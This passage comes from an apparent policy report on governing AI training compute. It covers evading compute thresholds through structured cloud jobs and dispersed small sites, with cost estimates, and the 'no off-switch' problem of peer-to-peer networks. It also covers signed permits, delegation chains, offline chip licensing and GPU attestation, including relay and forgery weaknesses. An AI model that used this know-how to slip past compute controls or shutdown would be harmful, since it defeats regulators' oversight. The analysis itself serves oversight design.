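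This method looks strong against sequential structuring, since adding up a customer's jobs is simple bookkeeping once the providers share their records. Seferis and Fist argue that masking would not defeat it either, because a disguise can add activity to a job but cannot reduce the operations that training needs. Parallel structuring is harder to detect. If two jobs exchange almost no data, nothing connects them, and Seferis and Fist name this as the one case in which their method fails. They thought it unlikely, because even a thousandfold cut in communication would leave conspicuous traffic at frontier scale. But the decentralised runs they had in mind trained models of at most about a billion parameters. Covenant-72B has since combined infrequent exchanges with 146-fold compression, so the margin for detection is now smaller.

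The scheme also depends on providers recognising the same customer behind different accounts or companies. Ansari reports that software can identify AI training with 95% accuracy when customers cooperate, but that nobody has systematically tested it against customers who try to mislead it. The largest obstacle is political, because governments would have to agree to pool the records. Fewer than ten providers can host frontier training, by Seferis and Fist's count, but they operate under American, European and Chinese law. Kryś and colleagues judged in 2025 that work on identity checks and monitoring was moving too slowly to contain the risk. Governments could probably prevent structuring through the cloud, but so far they have not.

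### Owning many small sites

A developer that buys its own chips has no cloud provider to report it. Rahman modelled this case under the strictest limit proposed, the 16 H100-equivalents per site in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. He assumed that the sites have ordinary internet connections and that the regulator is looking for them.

The model starts with throughput, the total number of operations that all the chips devote to the run, and applies two corrections:

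C_local = C_throughput × η

C_quality = C_local × χ

The efficiency factor η lies between 0 and 1 and accounts for the work that a run loses by being spread out. The result, *local-equivalent compute*, is what a single cluster would have needed to achieve the same thing. Rahman builds η from up to four parts, multiplied together:

- The first is the loss from exchanging updates rarely. It equals 1 − α log₁₀(H), where H is the number of steps between exchanges and α shrinks as models grow. For a model with 250 billion parameters, α is about 0.05, so H = 50 gives 0.91.
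- Compressing the updates costs about 1%, a figure that Rahman takes from Covenant-72B.
- Averaging copies that have drifted apart usually costs the most. This part ranges from 0.90 down to 0.15, and falls as the number of copies rises.
- Compressing the traffic between layers costs something too, but only if the developer divides the model itself between sites.

The second factor, χ, corrects for an inefficient ratio of training tokens to parameters. The best ratio for a given amount of compute comes from a scaling law. Rahman uses the Chinchilla law, which DeepMind researchers published in 2022, and Rahman's figures imply a best ratio of about 25 tokens per parameter. A small site has too little memory for a large model, so the evader has to train a smaller one on far more tokens than is efficient. *Quality-adjusted compute* is the amount that a single cluster would need to produce an equally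 good model at the best ratio.

The table gives Rahman's cheapest way of reaching each threshold. The column for operations performed comes from dividing the local-equivalent figure by η.

| Threshold | Hardware cost | Operations performed | Local-equivalent compute | Quality-adjusted compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP (treaty draft) | $1.6 million | 1.6 × 10²⁴ | 1.3 × 10²⁴ | 1.3 × 10²⁴ |
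| 10²⁵ FLOP (EU AI Act) | $31 million | 2.7 × 10²⁵ | 1.0 × 10²⁵ | 6.4 × 10²⁴ |
| 10²⁶ FLOP (California SB 53) | $3.8 billion | 2.5 × 10²⁶ | 1.0 × 10²⁶ | 2.1 × 10²⁵ |

A dispersed network's hardware costs rise much faster than its compute. Going from 10²⁴ to 10²⁵ FLOP multiplies the cost by 19, and going from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ multiplies it by another 124, because each additional site makes all the others less useful. These figures exclude electricity, premises and staff.

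In the European case, the chips perform 2.7 × 10²⁵ operations. With η at 0.37, this is equivalent to 1.0 × 10²⁵ operations in a single cluster. The model has 160 billion parameters and trains on seven times as many tokens as is optimal for its size, so χ is about 0.63, which reduces the equivalent to 6.4 × 10²⁴. The evader therefore uses more than four times as many operations as a well-planned run in one data centre would need to produce a model of the same quality.

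### What the evader gains

On these numbers, evading the present laws looks like poor value. Spending $31 million on hidden sites would produce a model worth 6.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, but a developer could openly train a better one in a single data centre without reaching the European threshold. The cheapest case in Rahman's results that yields a model worth more than 10²⁵ FLOP costs $441 million. Developers have even less reason to evade California's law, since its penalties go up to $1 million and the hardware needed to evade it costs $3.8 billion.

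Rahman points out that χ penalises moderately overtrained models too heavily. A smaller model is cheaper to run, so developers who expect many users train on more tokens than the Chinchilla law recommends. The correction is fair, but leaving χ out only raises the model to 1.0 × 10²⁵, exactly the European threshold.

The treaty draft is different because it would ban the model outright. With $1.6 million and two sites, an evader could train a model worth 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which no signatory could lawfully train anywhere. Thousands of companies could afford that. This is Rahman's most important result, though no government has yet adopted such a rule. A register that starts at 16 H100-equivalents can't enforce a ban at 10²⁴ FLOP by itself. Rahman therefore proposes limiting memory as well as computing power, and *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) lists this as a possible response. Rahman and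 Barnett both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours strict international limits on AI development.

### How far the estimates hold

Rahman fitted the efficiency terms to experiments with at most 16 billion parameters and 16 copies of the model, then extrapolated them to models 10 to 300 times as large and up to 250 times as many copies. How much this matters depends on the threshold. The treaty case has two sites, well within the tested range for copies, although its model is larger than any in the experiments. The European case has a few dozen sites, roughly twice the tested number. The Californian case has more than 4,000, so the estimates there are close to guesswork. Rahman reports that more cautious assumptions about compressing the traffic between layers would cut the quality-adjusted figure by 49% at 2,000 nodes.

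Two sources partly check Rahman's model. Covenant AI published its results after Rahman had built the first version, and its run achieved 146-fold compression, compared with the 16-fold Rahman had assumed. But only about 17 participants contributed to an average round, so the run is weak evidence about networks of hundreds of sites. Epoch AI estimates that spreading training over eight nodes multiplies the compute needed by 1.5, and that using 10,000 nodes multiplies it by six. The same trend gives a factor of about 2 for the European case, where Rahman's η implies 2.7. Rahman is more pessimistic than Epoch AI about what an evader could achieve, but both rely on many of the same experiments.

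Running time is a larger problem for the cost figures. Rahman lets each run last up to 740 days, using a formula for the longest run worth starting:

T = 1 / (g_H + g_S + g_I)

The three terms are the yearly growth rates (as natural logarithms) of chip performance per dollar, of algorithmic efficiency and of spending. If a run takes longer than T, a rival who starts later with better chips, better methods and more money will finish first. Rahman assumes that a treaty has slowed this growth to 6%, 50% and 3% a year:

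T = 1 / (0.058 + 0.405 + 0.030) ≈ 2.0 years

That is reasonable for the treaty, but the European and Californian laws do not slow progress. At current growth rates, the same formula gives about 4.5 months. Doing the same number of operations in that time would take over five times as much hardware. This raises the cost from $31 million to at least $165 million in the European case, and to about $20 billion in the Californian case. The true costs would be higher, because using more sites also lowers η.

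Long runs are also easier to discover, because employees have more time to talk and inspectors have more time to look. Rahman accepts this but replies that six-month runs would still exceed the thresholds by wide margins. A developer could achieve this by buying more hardware, but the cheapest cases in the table would fall short, because a quarter of the time allows only a quarter of the operations. The $31 million case would reach about 7 × 10²⁴ operations, which is below the European threshold.

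Data may be the tightest limit. Rahman assumes that the evader never has to repeat training text, and acknowledges that this is generous at the upper end, where a run would need "tens of trillions of unique tokens". But Rahman's figures for the Californian case, 2.5 × 10²⁶ operations on a model with 180 billion parameters, imply about 235 trillion tokens by the 6ND formula, 15 times as many as Meta used for Llama 3.1-405B. An evader would have to repeat the data many times, and a model learns less from each repetition. The European case needs about 28 trillion tokens, which is demanding but much closer to what large developers have collected.

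Despite these problems, a dispersed network could still escape the treaty threshold. Escaping the European threshold would be considerably more expensive, and whether a network could escape the Californian one is in serious doubt. Better training methods could make evasion easier again, and Google and others are working on them for ordinary commercial reasons.

### Networks with nobody in charge

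An open network has to advertise for participants, so it can hardly keep a training run secret. A government would instead struggle to find someone who can comply with an order. Kryś and colleagues describe how a network can still have a centre, either a single server that merges the updates or an organisation that assigns the work and monitors the machines. A true peer-to-peer network would have neither. Participants would join without anyone's approval, check one another's work through cryptographic proofs and reorganise themselves whenever a machine dropped out.

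Anyone with suitable hardware could join the Covenant-72B training run, but whoever controlled its validator program could have stopped it, so it was not a network of this kind.

The underlying network was also partly centralised. Covenant AI coordinated its run through Bittensor, a blockchain network that pays contributors in its own currency, and left it in April 2026. According to The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre': Covenant AI exits Bittensor, TAO drops 15%* (2026), Covenant's founder, Sam Dare, accused the Bittensor co-founder Jacob Steeves of never having given up control. Dare said that Steeves had suspended payments to Covenant's part of the network and shut down some of its infrastructure. These are one side's claims in a business dispute, and Steeves's response did not address them. Whichever side is right, three people jointly held the keys for upgrading the network,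 so a regulator would have had at least three people to contact besides Covenant AI.

Networks could remove these central points over time, and some developers intend to. That worries Kryś and colleagues because many proposals for handling a dangerous AI system depend on a government being able to shut it down. Publishing a model's weights already makes that less certain, but running a large model for many users still takes specialised chips, most of them in large clusters where a government can intervene. A peer-to-peer network might both train and run a model without any such cluster. Kryś and colleagues call this the "no off-switch" problem and note that people who build decentralised AI also recognise it but have no clear solution so far.

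Even if a government halted a DiLoCo run halfway, each participant would still have a full copy of the half-trained model and could continue training it later with others. Barnett considers it practically impossible to prove that every copy of a model is gone. A frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train, but a few are enough to run it. An off-switch is therefore most useful before the model becomes dangerous, so someone has to notice the run early. Training methods that give each participant only some of the model's layers would help a little, because no participant could continue alone.

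Kryś and colleagues do not conclude that governments should suppress these networks. Decentralised training could let people use private data without handing it over, and could keep control of AI from concentrating in a few companies. They think intervention may be unnecessary if the networks stay well behind the frontier and defences against misuse improve.

### Funded evaders and volunteers

Rahman concludes that distributed training can cross every existing or proposed compute threshold, while Epoch AI expects open networks to stay behind the frontier for the rest of this decade. Both can be right because they address different questions. Rahman asks what a developer with money and a reason to hide could build from small sites. Epoch asks how many chips a public network could attract from people who have other uses for them, and assumes that frontier companies will keep building efficient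 data centres. Rahman also measures against fixed legal thresholds, whereas Epoch measures against a moving frontier. Epoch warns that open networks limit which models a regulation can reach if its enforcement depends on finding large data centres.

The compute-governance researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz called the fears overstated in Transformer's 2025 article *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*. Only about a dozen companies owned enough data-centre capacity for a frontier model, even counting all their sites, so governments had few companies to watch. According to Transformer, anyone who spread a run over small sites would also need new fibre-optic cables between them, and the construction would be easy to notice.

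The point about cables is weaker now that Covenant-72B has been trained over the public internet. The point about ownership still holds at 10²⁶ FLOP, where the hardware costs billions, but not at 10²⁴ FLOP, where it costs less than many houses in San Francisco or London. Transformer also quotes Ege Erdil, then at Epoch AI, who thought it almost impossible to train a frontier model on a network of ordinary computers. Nothing since has contradicted him, as each participant in Covenant-72B needed at least eight data-centre chips. The article acknowledged that reinforcement learning, which is easier to distribute, might change this.

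At the other extreme, Ansari cites Mueller's argument that AI compute is "just distributed computing", so governing it would mean controlling all distributed computing, which Mueller considers unrealistic at best. Ansari calls this the strongest sceptical position in the literature. The argument would be decisive if large training runs could use any computer, but so far they have depended on specialised chips from very few manufacturers.

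Kryś and colleagues also argue that compute still matters. Low-communication methods change how developers can connect their chips without reducing the number they need, and Rahman's η shows that a dispersed run needs more of them. The largest companies can adopt any improvement in these methods themselves. Fast memory, often nearly half the cost of an advanced chip, also keeps the best hardware out of most people's reach. Kryś and colleagues therefore expect export controls on chips to remain useful even if data centres become harder to find.

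Tracking chips works better than tracking buildings, but coverage has to be very high. Barnett notes that most AI computing power is still in relatively few large data centres, and warns that the absolute number of untracked chips matters more than their share. Rahman's European case needs at most about 550 H100-equivalents, out of roughly 15.7 million worldwide. A register that covered 99% of the world's stock would still miss about 157,000, twice as many as the Californian case requires.

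## Signed records of who authorised a run

Even a complete register of chips would show only who owns the hardware, not whether anyone had permitted a particular training run on it. In a network of independent organisations, permission can be hard to establish even when everyone is honest. The five-member federation from the first section has five sets of accounts and may have to obey the laws of five countries. If a regulator asks a year later who allowed site 3 to do its fifth of a 10²⁵ FLOP run, someone has to produce evidence that does not depend on trusting site 3. An *authority record* is a signed statement of who permits whom to run which computation, within what limits and for how long.

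### Identity, permission and authority

A request to run something on another organisation's machines raises three separate questions: who is asking, what they may do, and under whose authority they may do it. Fenoglio and Treleaven (2026), in *Federated Computing as Code*, point out that people often confuse them. Confusing them does little harm inside one company. An engineer's login establishes her identity, and the platform looks up her role in a permissions table. Nobody asks about authority, because the company owns the machines, the table and the data.

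Suppose an engineer at site 1 starts a job at site 3. Site 3's login system can confirm that her account is valid, and the site's table may let that account use 2,000 chips. But neither shows who approved the job, whether that person had the right to commit the chips, or whether the approval covered the model being trained.

The platform's log isn't enough to establish authorisation either. It may record that the system admitted the job at 14:02 but not under which rule, and an administrator may have changed the rules since. An auditor then has to reconstruct the decision from old settings and incomplete logs. Site 3 also controls the log, so a regulator who distrusts site 3 gains little from reading it.

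Fenoglio and Treleaven describe two further problems. The first is that each site translates the others' rules into its own system. As partners and software change, exceptions accumulate until the shared rules mean something different at every site. The second is that platforms tend to treat membership as permission for everything. An organisation allowed to take part in training may have no right to download the finished weights, and that distinction matters a great deal for AI oversight.

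### From an organisation's key to a single request

Federated Computing as Code (FCaC) makes every request carry its own proof of authority. The member organisations write their rules in a machine-readable form, and a program turns the rules that a machine can check into signed tokens. A training job then goes through five steps:

1. Each organisation creates a root key pair and proves to the others that it controls the private key. Fenoglio and Treleaven call this "Key Your Organization". The public keys go into a registry, and every site keeps a local copy.
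2. An organisation that wants to permit something issues a *capability token*. The token lists the permitted operations and contains the fingerprint of one holder's public key. The issuer signs it.
3. To use the token, the holder signs the details of the particular request, together with a number that is good only once. This proves that the holder has the private key matching the fingerprint.
4. The receiving site checks the issuer's signature, the holder's signature, and whether the token covers the request.
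5. If all the checks succeed, the site admits the request. If any of them fails, the site rejects it, and no administrator can make an exception.

A token needs the holder's signature to work, so someone who steals a token can't use it without the holder's private key. The one-time number stops an eavesdropper from reusing a valid request they have recorded.

The site can make these checks without contacting the issuer or any central server. Two sites with the same registry and the same request will always get the same result. An auditor can repeat the checks later if the site kept the request, the token and the keys it used.

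The check is simple because it covers only rules that a site can apply from the request, the token and the current time, such as a permit to train between two dates. Fenoglio and Treleaven call these rules "constitutional", and call rules that depend on past events or on judgement "procedural". Each site's own systems handle the procedural rules, which include patient consent, limits on how often someone may use a service, and any rule of the form "after X, Y must happen within 24 hours". A site can therefore turn down a request that has passed the boundary check.

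### A permit for one training run

Each permitted operation in a token is a *capability tuple*:

τ = (r, a, s, c)

Here r is the resource, a the action, s the scope and c the set of restrictions. Fenoglio and Treleaven give the example of a hospital that lets a clinic train a model on one dataset, for one study, between two dates. A permit for site 3's share of the example run could look like this:

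| Part | Entry in the permit |
|---|---|
| Resource (r) | 2,000 H100s at site 3 |
| Action (a) | Train |
| Scope (s) | Run 17: 200 billion parameters, 8.4 trillion tokens, training code with a stated hash |
| Restrictions (c) | Valid 1–31 March 2027; at most 2.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP at this site; no export of weights; holder may not pass the permit on |

At the speed in the Commission's H100 example, site 3 would need about 24 days for this work, so a one-month permit leaves a week to spare. A request on 5 March to train with the stated code would pass, but a request to export the weights or train with different code would fail.

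The hash of the training code follows a suggestion by Fenoglio and Treleaven for automated share trading, where a hash would identify the exact version of a strategy that a firm had approved. They do not discuss compute limits, though the format has room for one. Other evidence, such as hardware attestation, is needed to show that site 3 really ran the approved program.

### What the prototype tested

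Fenoglio and Treleaven built a small open-source version of FCaC and tried it on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The images stood in for medical scans, and groups such as even and odd digits stood in for groups of patients.

In the first test, the software activated a joint project only after two hospitals had both approved it. The second test issued a token and then sent several requests. The software admitted a request to read aggregated tumour measurements without personal data. It rejected a request with the wrong purpose, one for the wrong group of patients, and one from an intruder who had the token but not the matching key. In the third test, a user asked a model to classify a digit. The prediction ran only if the token covered the right group, and the service then hid any answers outside that group.

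These results show that the checks work on a handful of requests, but nobody measured how the system performs with many simultaneous projects or heavy traffic, so they are not evidence of how it would handle a large training run. The prototype also kept its signing keys on an ordinary disk, while a real deployment would need protected hardware.

The most serious gap for a training permit is that the prototype's tokens are not tied to a particular project. A token allows a type of operation on any project active at the time, so a permit for run 17 would also work for run 18 if both were active. Fenoglio and Treleaven consider this easy to fix by putting the project's identifier in the token, but they had not yet evaluated that version.

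### Passing permission on

Permission for a run often passes through several parties. A regulator might authorise the federation, the federation might authorise site 3, and site 3 might authorise the contractor who starts the job. An auditor then needs every record in the chain, and has to know that nobody inserted a false one.

Liu and Yu (2026), in *Attesting Outputs and Delegation Ancestry in Multi-Agent AI Systems*, studied such chains for AI agents that hand tasks to one another across company boundaries. The problem is much the same for organisations that pass on permission to train. They compared three designs:

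- In a *signed linked list*, each new record contains a hash of the record before it. Only the party receiving the permission signs the new record.
- A *Merkle chain* replaces that hash with one that summarises the whole chain so far. Again, only the recipient signs.
- In a *co-signed* chain, the party giving the permission and the party receiving it both sign the link.

As long as every private key stays secret, all three designs detect when someone removes a record, alters one or moves one in from another chain. Each record also carries a signed count of the steps above it, so nobody can present a shortened chain as complete. Liu and Yu tried 27,000 altered chains, and their software rejected every one. They acknowledge that this tests the software more than the security of the designs.

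The designs differ in what a thief can do with a stolen key. Suppose a thief has the contractor's key and can see site 3's records. In a linked list or a Merkle chain, the thief can write a new record that names site 3 as the source of the permission, compute the correct hash and sign it. The record passes every check, although site 3 never gave that permission. In a co-signed chain the forgery fails, because the link also needs site 3's signature. If the thief has both keys, none of the designs prevents the forgery.

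Co-signing adds little delay. In a test across three Amazon data centres, Liu and Yu's system took 3.7 milliseconds on average to issue a co-signed chain and 5.0 milliseconds to check it. The main drawback is that the party giving permission must be online to sign, and the delegation fails if it does not respond. That could be a nuisance for agents that delegate tasks all day, but it hardly matters for a training permit that lasts weeks. Co-signing therefore seems clearly the better choice when one organisation delegates to another.

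### Expiry, revocation and stolen keys

A regulator may need to withdraw a permit early, for instance because a safety test has gone badly or someone has stolen a key. Withdrawing an issuer's key is fairly simple, since each site deletes it from its copy of the registry and stops accepting tokens that rely on it. But this also cancels every other permit from the same issuer. To cancel a single token or delegation, the issuer has to send every site a revocation notice. Because sites check tokens without contacting anyone, a site that has not received the notice will keep admitting requests that rely on the cancelled token or delegation.

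Neither prototype can immediately revoke authority at every site. Fenoglio and Treleaven implemented expiry dates and key replacement, but not immediate revocation of a token or delegation, which they left to future work. In Liu and Yu's system, a site can stop trusting a key, but the system does not notify other sites.

The alternative is to issue short-lived permits and refuse to renew them if the regulator changes its mind. How long they should last depends on the amount of hardware. At the speed used above, 10,000 H100s perform 4.2 × 10²³ operations a day. A network of that size with 30 days left on its permits could do another 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is more than the European threshold. With a week left, it could do 3.0 × 10²⁴. Daily renewal therefore makes sense for a large network. Monthly renewal would probably be enough for a cluster of 16 H100s, which could do only 2 × 10²² FLOP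 in a month.

Expiry also has to apply to jobs that are already running. FCaC checks a request when it arrives, so a job admitted on the last day of a permit could continue for weeks unless the site stops it. In low-communication training, the permit could be checked again each time the nodes pause to exchange updates, which they did at least once an hour in INTELLECT-1 and Covenant-72B.

### Why a compute cap needs a running count

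The boundary check keeps no record of earlier requests, so it cannot by itself enforce a limit on total compute. Suppose the federation issues one token that allows 1.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP and is valid at all five sites. Each site checks the token and admits the job. No site has a record of what the others have admitted, so the holder could use the full amount at every site, or 5.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP in all. Even at a single site, the holder could sign a new request the next day and the check would treat it like the first.

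This is an inference from the design, since Fenoglio and Treleaven do not discuss compute caps, but it seems safe because they leave quotas to each site's own systems. Liu and Yu had the same difficulty with a rule that limits how many delegations one party may make. Each delegation is valid on its own, so the checking software has to keep a counter for every party.

The simplest remedy is to split the cap in advance. The issuer gives each site a separate permit for 2.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and each site meters its own use. The total stays within the cap as long as the permits add up to no more than the cap and every meter is accurate. But the split is fixed, while in a system such as Decoupled DiLoCo, machines join and leave during the run. If site 3 breaks down after using half its allowance, 1.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP remains, and the issuer needs good evidence that this remainder is unused before giving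 it to another site.

Smaller permits would make the split more flexible. The issuer could create 100 permits of 1.0 × 10²³ FLOP each, which the sites draw from a common pool as needed. One permit would keep a site with 2,000 H100s busy for about 28 hours. The pool has to keep a record of which permits it has handed out, which amounts to a running count, and a site has to stop training if it can't reach the pool for much more than a day. The members would also have to agree on who runs the pool. Fenoglio and Treleaven note that a blockchain could handle the allocation of resources behind the boundary check, which would avoid putting one member in charge.

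All these arrangements depend on each site measuring its own compute honestly. Linking the permits to evidence of what each site actually ran is a separate task.

### Chips that stop without a licence

Building the meter into the chip makes it harder to falsify. Under *offline licensing*, which Kulp and colleagues at the research organisation RAND described in 2024, an AI chip works only while it has a current signed licence. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a version in which a regulator or treaty partner signs a licence containing the chip's identity, an expiry date and a fixed amount of FLOP or running time. The chip checks the signature and counts down its allowance. It needs no internet connection, because someone can deliver the next licence on a physical drive.

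The chip also has to reject any licence it has already used. It can do this by generating a fresh random number for each renewal and accepting only a licence that contains that number. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) puts the renewal message at about 10 kilobytes in its own design, but warns that operators of isolated data centres may still worry about leaks.

Licences of this kind would help with the running count. A regulator could give each of 10,000 chips a budget of 1.0 × 10²¹ FLOP, and together they could not exceed 1.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP, even if the sites never communicated. *Resourced Authority* (2026), which applies the idea to AI agents already in use, has a slow process outside the chip decide on the licence and a fast meter on the chip enforce it.

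A simple budget limits the chip's total work but not the size of any one run, so an operator with licences for two runs could use both on the same model. The licence in *Resourced Authority* includes a model identifier, which would prevent this only if the chip could reliably identify the model it was running.

Regulators could also require licences only for very large runs, or allow some basic safe uses without a licence, as *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) suggests. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes a variant in which chips regularly send certificates of their work to the verifier and lose some functions if they receive no confirmation. That would give operators a reason to hand over complete records.

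Whoever holds the signing key decides which runs go ahead, so the choice of signatories is a political question. If a signature from any one of several governments is enough, the most lenient government sets the standard for everybody. If every government must sign, each of them can shut down the others' chips. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* also considers requiring a majority, which avoids both extremes but would still let the majority shut down everyone else's chips.

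No AI chip on sale in December 2026 is publicly known to need a regulator's licence to train a model. CNAS (2024), a Washington think tank, noted that some companies already used similar hardware licences commercially, but the proposals for AI oversight are still designs. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* proposes placing thousands of security blocks throughout each chip. New hardware usually takes years to design and manufacture, and replacing the chips already in use takes even longer.

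A firmware update (a change to the low-level software that controls the chip) could be introduced much sooner than new hardware. Public documentation suggests that NVIDIA's H100 can already do what this requires, which is to check that its firmware is genuine, block a return to older versions and store data securely. Without new hardware, though, an owner willing to tamper physically with the chip might defeat the licence. A firmware scheme might therefore work for companies that expect inspections, but a treaty could not rely on it against a hostile state.

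### Signatures that must last for years

A training permit may last a month, but an investigator may need to check it several years later, after the model has caused harm or one government has accused another of breaking a treaty. The permit's signature must still be convincing then, and events in December 2026 made that less certain for the most common kinds of signature.

In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that researchers at the two companies had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The statement does not name the affected algorithms. The companies say the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the US post-quantum standards, a newer set of algorithms designed to resist quantum computers. Both companies will move their own systems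 to those standards by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than planned.

NIST (2026), the US agency that publishes the standards, assessed the results Anthropic had reported and remained confident in the standards. The NSA (the US signals intelligence agency) and two other government bodies had already judged, in a joint statement on 2 December, that the discoveries did not present "an immediate and widespread threat" to the cryptography in use, but they called for faster upgrades.

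Outsiders have tried to work out which algorithms are weak. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, studied the list of algorithms that the NSA told operators to look for in their systems. He concluded that 256-bit elliptic curves, which the popular signature scheme Ed25519 uses, are probably broken or much weaker than people thought. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, is less sure. The NSA already preferred larger curves and long keys for RSA, an older and equally common scheme, so its list might have looked the same without any new attack. Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, quotes Matthew Prince, the chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, who had received a briefing and advised people to assume that the problem affects anything using RSA or elliptic curves.

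Valsorda's conclusion matters for authority records because Liu and Yu's prototype signs with Ed25519, and Fenoglio and Treleaven's tests use EdDSA, the family that includes Ed25519. Both designs could use a different signature scheme, and Liu and Yu explicitly allow for this. Valsorda's conclusion may turn out to be wrong, but it would still be unwise to start issuing long-lived permits with these signatures now.

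A broken signature scheme would make old records unreliable as well as new ones. Someone who could compute a regulator's private key from its public key could write a permit in 2030, date it March 2027 and sign it in the regulator's name. Nobody could tell the forgery from a real permit by the signature alone, so the real permits would lose their value as evidence.

ML-DSA, the post-quantum signature standard that the NSA recommends, is the obvious choice for new records. Its signatures are a few kilobytes, compared with 64 bytes for Ed25519, but the extra size is trivial for a permit covering thousands of chips. Valsorda accepts 3,072-bit RSA keys or the P-384 curve only as a stopgap where ML-DSA is not yet available.

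A finished standard is also safer than a newer candidate. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported in July that researchers using Claude Mythos Preview had significantly weakened HAWK, a signature scheme also designed to resist quantum computers. No production system was affected, but the result shows that a "post-quantum" label doesn't guarantee security. For the most important records, an issuer could sign with both ML-DSA and an unrelated scheme, and tell verifiers to accept a record only if both signatures are valid, so that a forger would have to break both schemes.

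Older records need protection before forgery becomes practical. An archive can sign each record and its original signature with ML-DSA, to show that the record existed when the archive signed it. The regulator can also hold hashes of records as commitments. If it has held a hash of site 3's permit since March 2027, it can detect a later substitute, even one signed with a stolen or broken key.

No one can be certain which algorithm will fail next, so organisations also need to be able to replace one quickly. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, described this ability as the real measure of readiness. Hurst warns that adding a new root key is not enough, because any system that still trusts the old key will accept forgeries made with it. In FCaC every site keeps its own copy of the registry, so a single site that still had an old key could admit a forged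 permit.

Licensed chips would be the hardest case. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) lists forged licences as a key risk of offline licensing. Hurst advises buyers to ask vendors before purchase how they would change the algorithm that a device uses to check its firmware, in case the answer is to replace the board. The same question applies to the algorithm that a chip uses to check licences. If a chip can check only one kind of signature and someone learns to forge it, the regulator loses control of that chip for the rest of its working life.

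## What hardware attestation can prove

A signed permit shows what site 3 was allowed to run in March 2027, but not what its chips did. *Attestation* is signed evidence from a device or program about its identity, its state or what it ran. The signing key is stored inside the chip, so the evidence should be reliable even if the chip's owner is dishonest, provided nobody has extracted the key.

Chip makers developed attestation for commercial reasons. Before a hospital uploads patient records to rented cloud chips, it wants to know that the cloud company can't read them. The company offers a *trusted execution environment*, a part of a processor designed to protect code and data from the machine's operator. Attestation shows the hospital that this environment is genuine. A verifier of AI training would use the same tool in a harder situation, because the operator it distrusts has the chips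 in its own building.

### One attestation from start to finish

Most large training runs use graphics processing units (GPUs), and the H100 is one of them. Suppose a regulator wants to check one H100 at site 3. The check has five steps:

1. During manufacture, NVIDIA burns a unique secret key into the chip, where nobody can change it. NVIDIA also issues a certificate, a signed statement that the key belongs to a genuine device.
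2. When the GPU starts, it loads only firmware that carries NVIDIA's signature. It also records *measurements*, which are hashes of the firmware, together with its security settings.
3. The regulator sends a fresh random number, called a nonce.
4. The GPU puts the nonce, the measurements and the settings into a report, and signs it with a key derived from the one in step 1.
5. The regulator checks the certificate, the signature and the nonce, and compares the measurements with a list of approved values.

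In *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025), Gu, Stephen and colleagues used patents, driver code and their own experiments to work out how the H100 performs attestation. *EnclaveX* (2026) describes the same exchange, in which the verifier sends a nonce and the GPU returns a signed report. The approved values for checking the report come from a public NVIDIA service, which is documented on a page of the IETF, the internet standards body.

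The nonce stops site 3 from sending an old report again after loading different firmware, just as the one-time number protects a permit request. The measurements can cover a whole sequence of programs if the machine hashes each one together with the result so far:

m_new = H(m_old, next program)

If the second of ten programs differs from the approved version, the final value will be wrong, and none of the later programs can correct it.

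The GPU's report covers only the GPU. The program that directs it runs on an ordinary processor (CPU) in the same server, so NVIDIA's protected mode also needs a *confidential virtual machine*, an isolated software environment that a recent Intel or AMD processor encrypts. The CPU produces its own signed report, which includes a measurement of the software loaded at launch. Intel offers a service that checks the CPU report and forwards the GPU report to NVIDIA. According to NVIDIA's white paper *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025), programs can run on the GPU only after attestation succeeds.

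### What a passing report leaves open

If both reports pass, the regulator knows that a genuine H100 with approved firmware has just responded, and that the server launched a known set of software. These checks would expose a counterfeit chip or outdated firmware, and would also expose a modified training program if the CPU had measured that program.

An attestation report doesn't show what a run is for, because a GPU has the same firmware whether it trains a language model or simulates the weather. Even if the CPU's measurement includes the training code, it usually doesn't cover the data, which are loaded later. The report also doesn't record total compute, so a chip that passes on 1 March and 31 March could have run all month or sat idle in between. It covers only the devices that received a challenge, so a site could pass 2,000 checks while another 500 GPUs ran unchecked in the next room.

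An approved hash also means little unless someone has examined the software behind it. *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026), from the Trusted Computing Group, the industry body that writes many of the standards, recommends either one thorough audit that every customer can rely on or publishing the software so that anyone can inspect it. A public log of published versions would at least prevent an operator from installing a malicious version and hiding it afterwards.

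Another difficulty is that the chip answering the challenge may not be the one doing the work. If a server forwards the challenge to a genuine GPU elsewhere, the response will still have a fresh nonce and a valid signature. In a June conference talk, NVIDIA engineers Nertney and Gilson (2026) listed such relay and substitution attacks among the open problems. The remedy is to bind the parts of a machine together, so that each part's report also identifies the others.

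### Protected AI chips in late 2026

The industry calls these protections confidential computing. NVIDIA supports it on its last three generations of data-centre chips, Hopper (which includes the H100), Blackwell and Rubin, according to NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions*. The main change between generations has been the number of chips that can share one protected environment.

On Hopper, eight GPUs can form a protected group, and attestation also covers the switches between them. But traffic over NVLink, the fast connection between GPUs, is unencrypted in this mode because NVIDIA removed the encryption to improve performance. Blackwell encrypts these links for up to eight GPUs. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) reports that Blackwell, unlike Hopper, also encrypts the GPU's memory.

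The Rubin generation extends protection to a whole rack. The Vera Rubin NVL72 contains 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs, and VentureBeat reported that it encrypts every connection among them. NVIDIA lists it as in full production. The switches and network cards can also produce attestation reports, according to NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing*, so a verifier can check these parts instead of trusting them.

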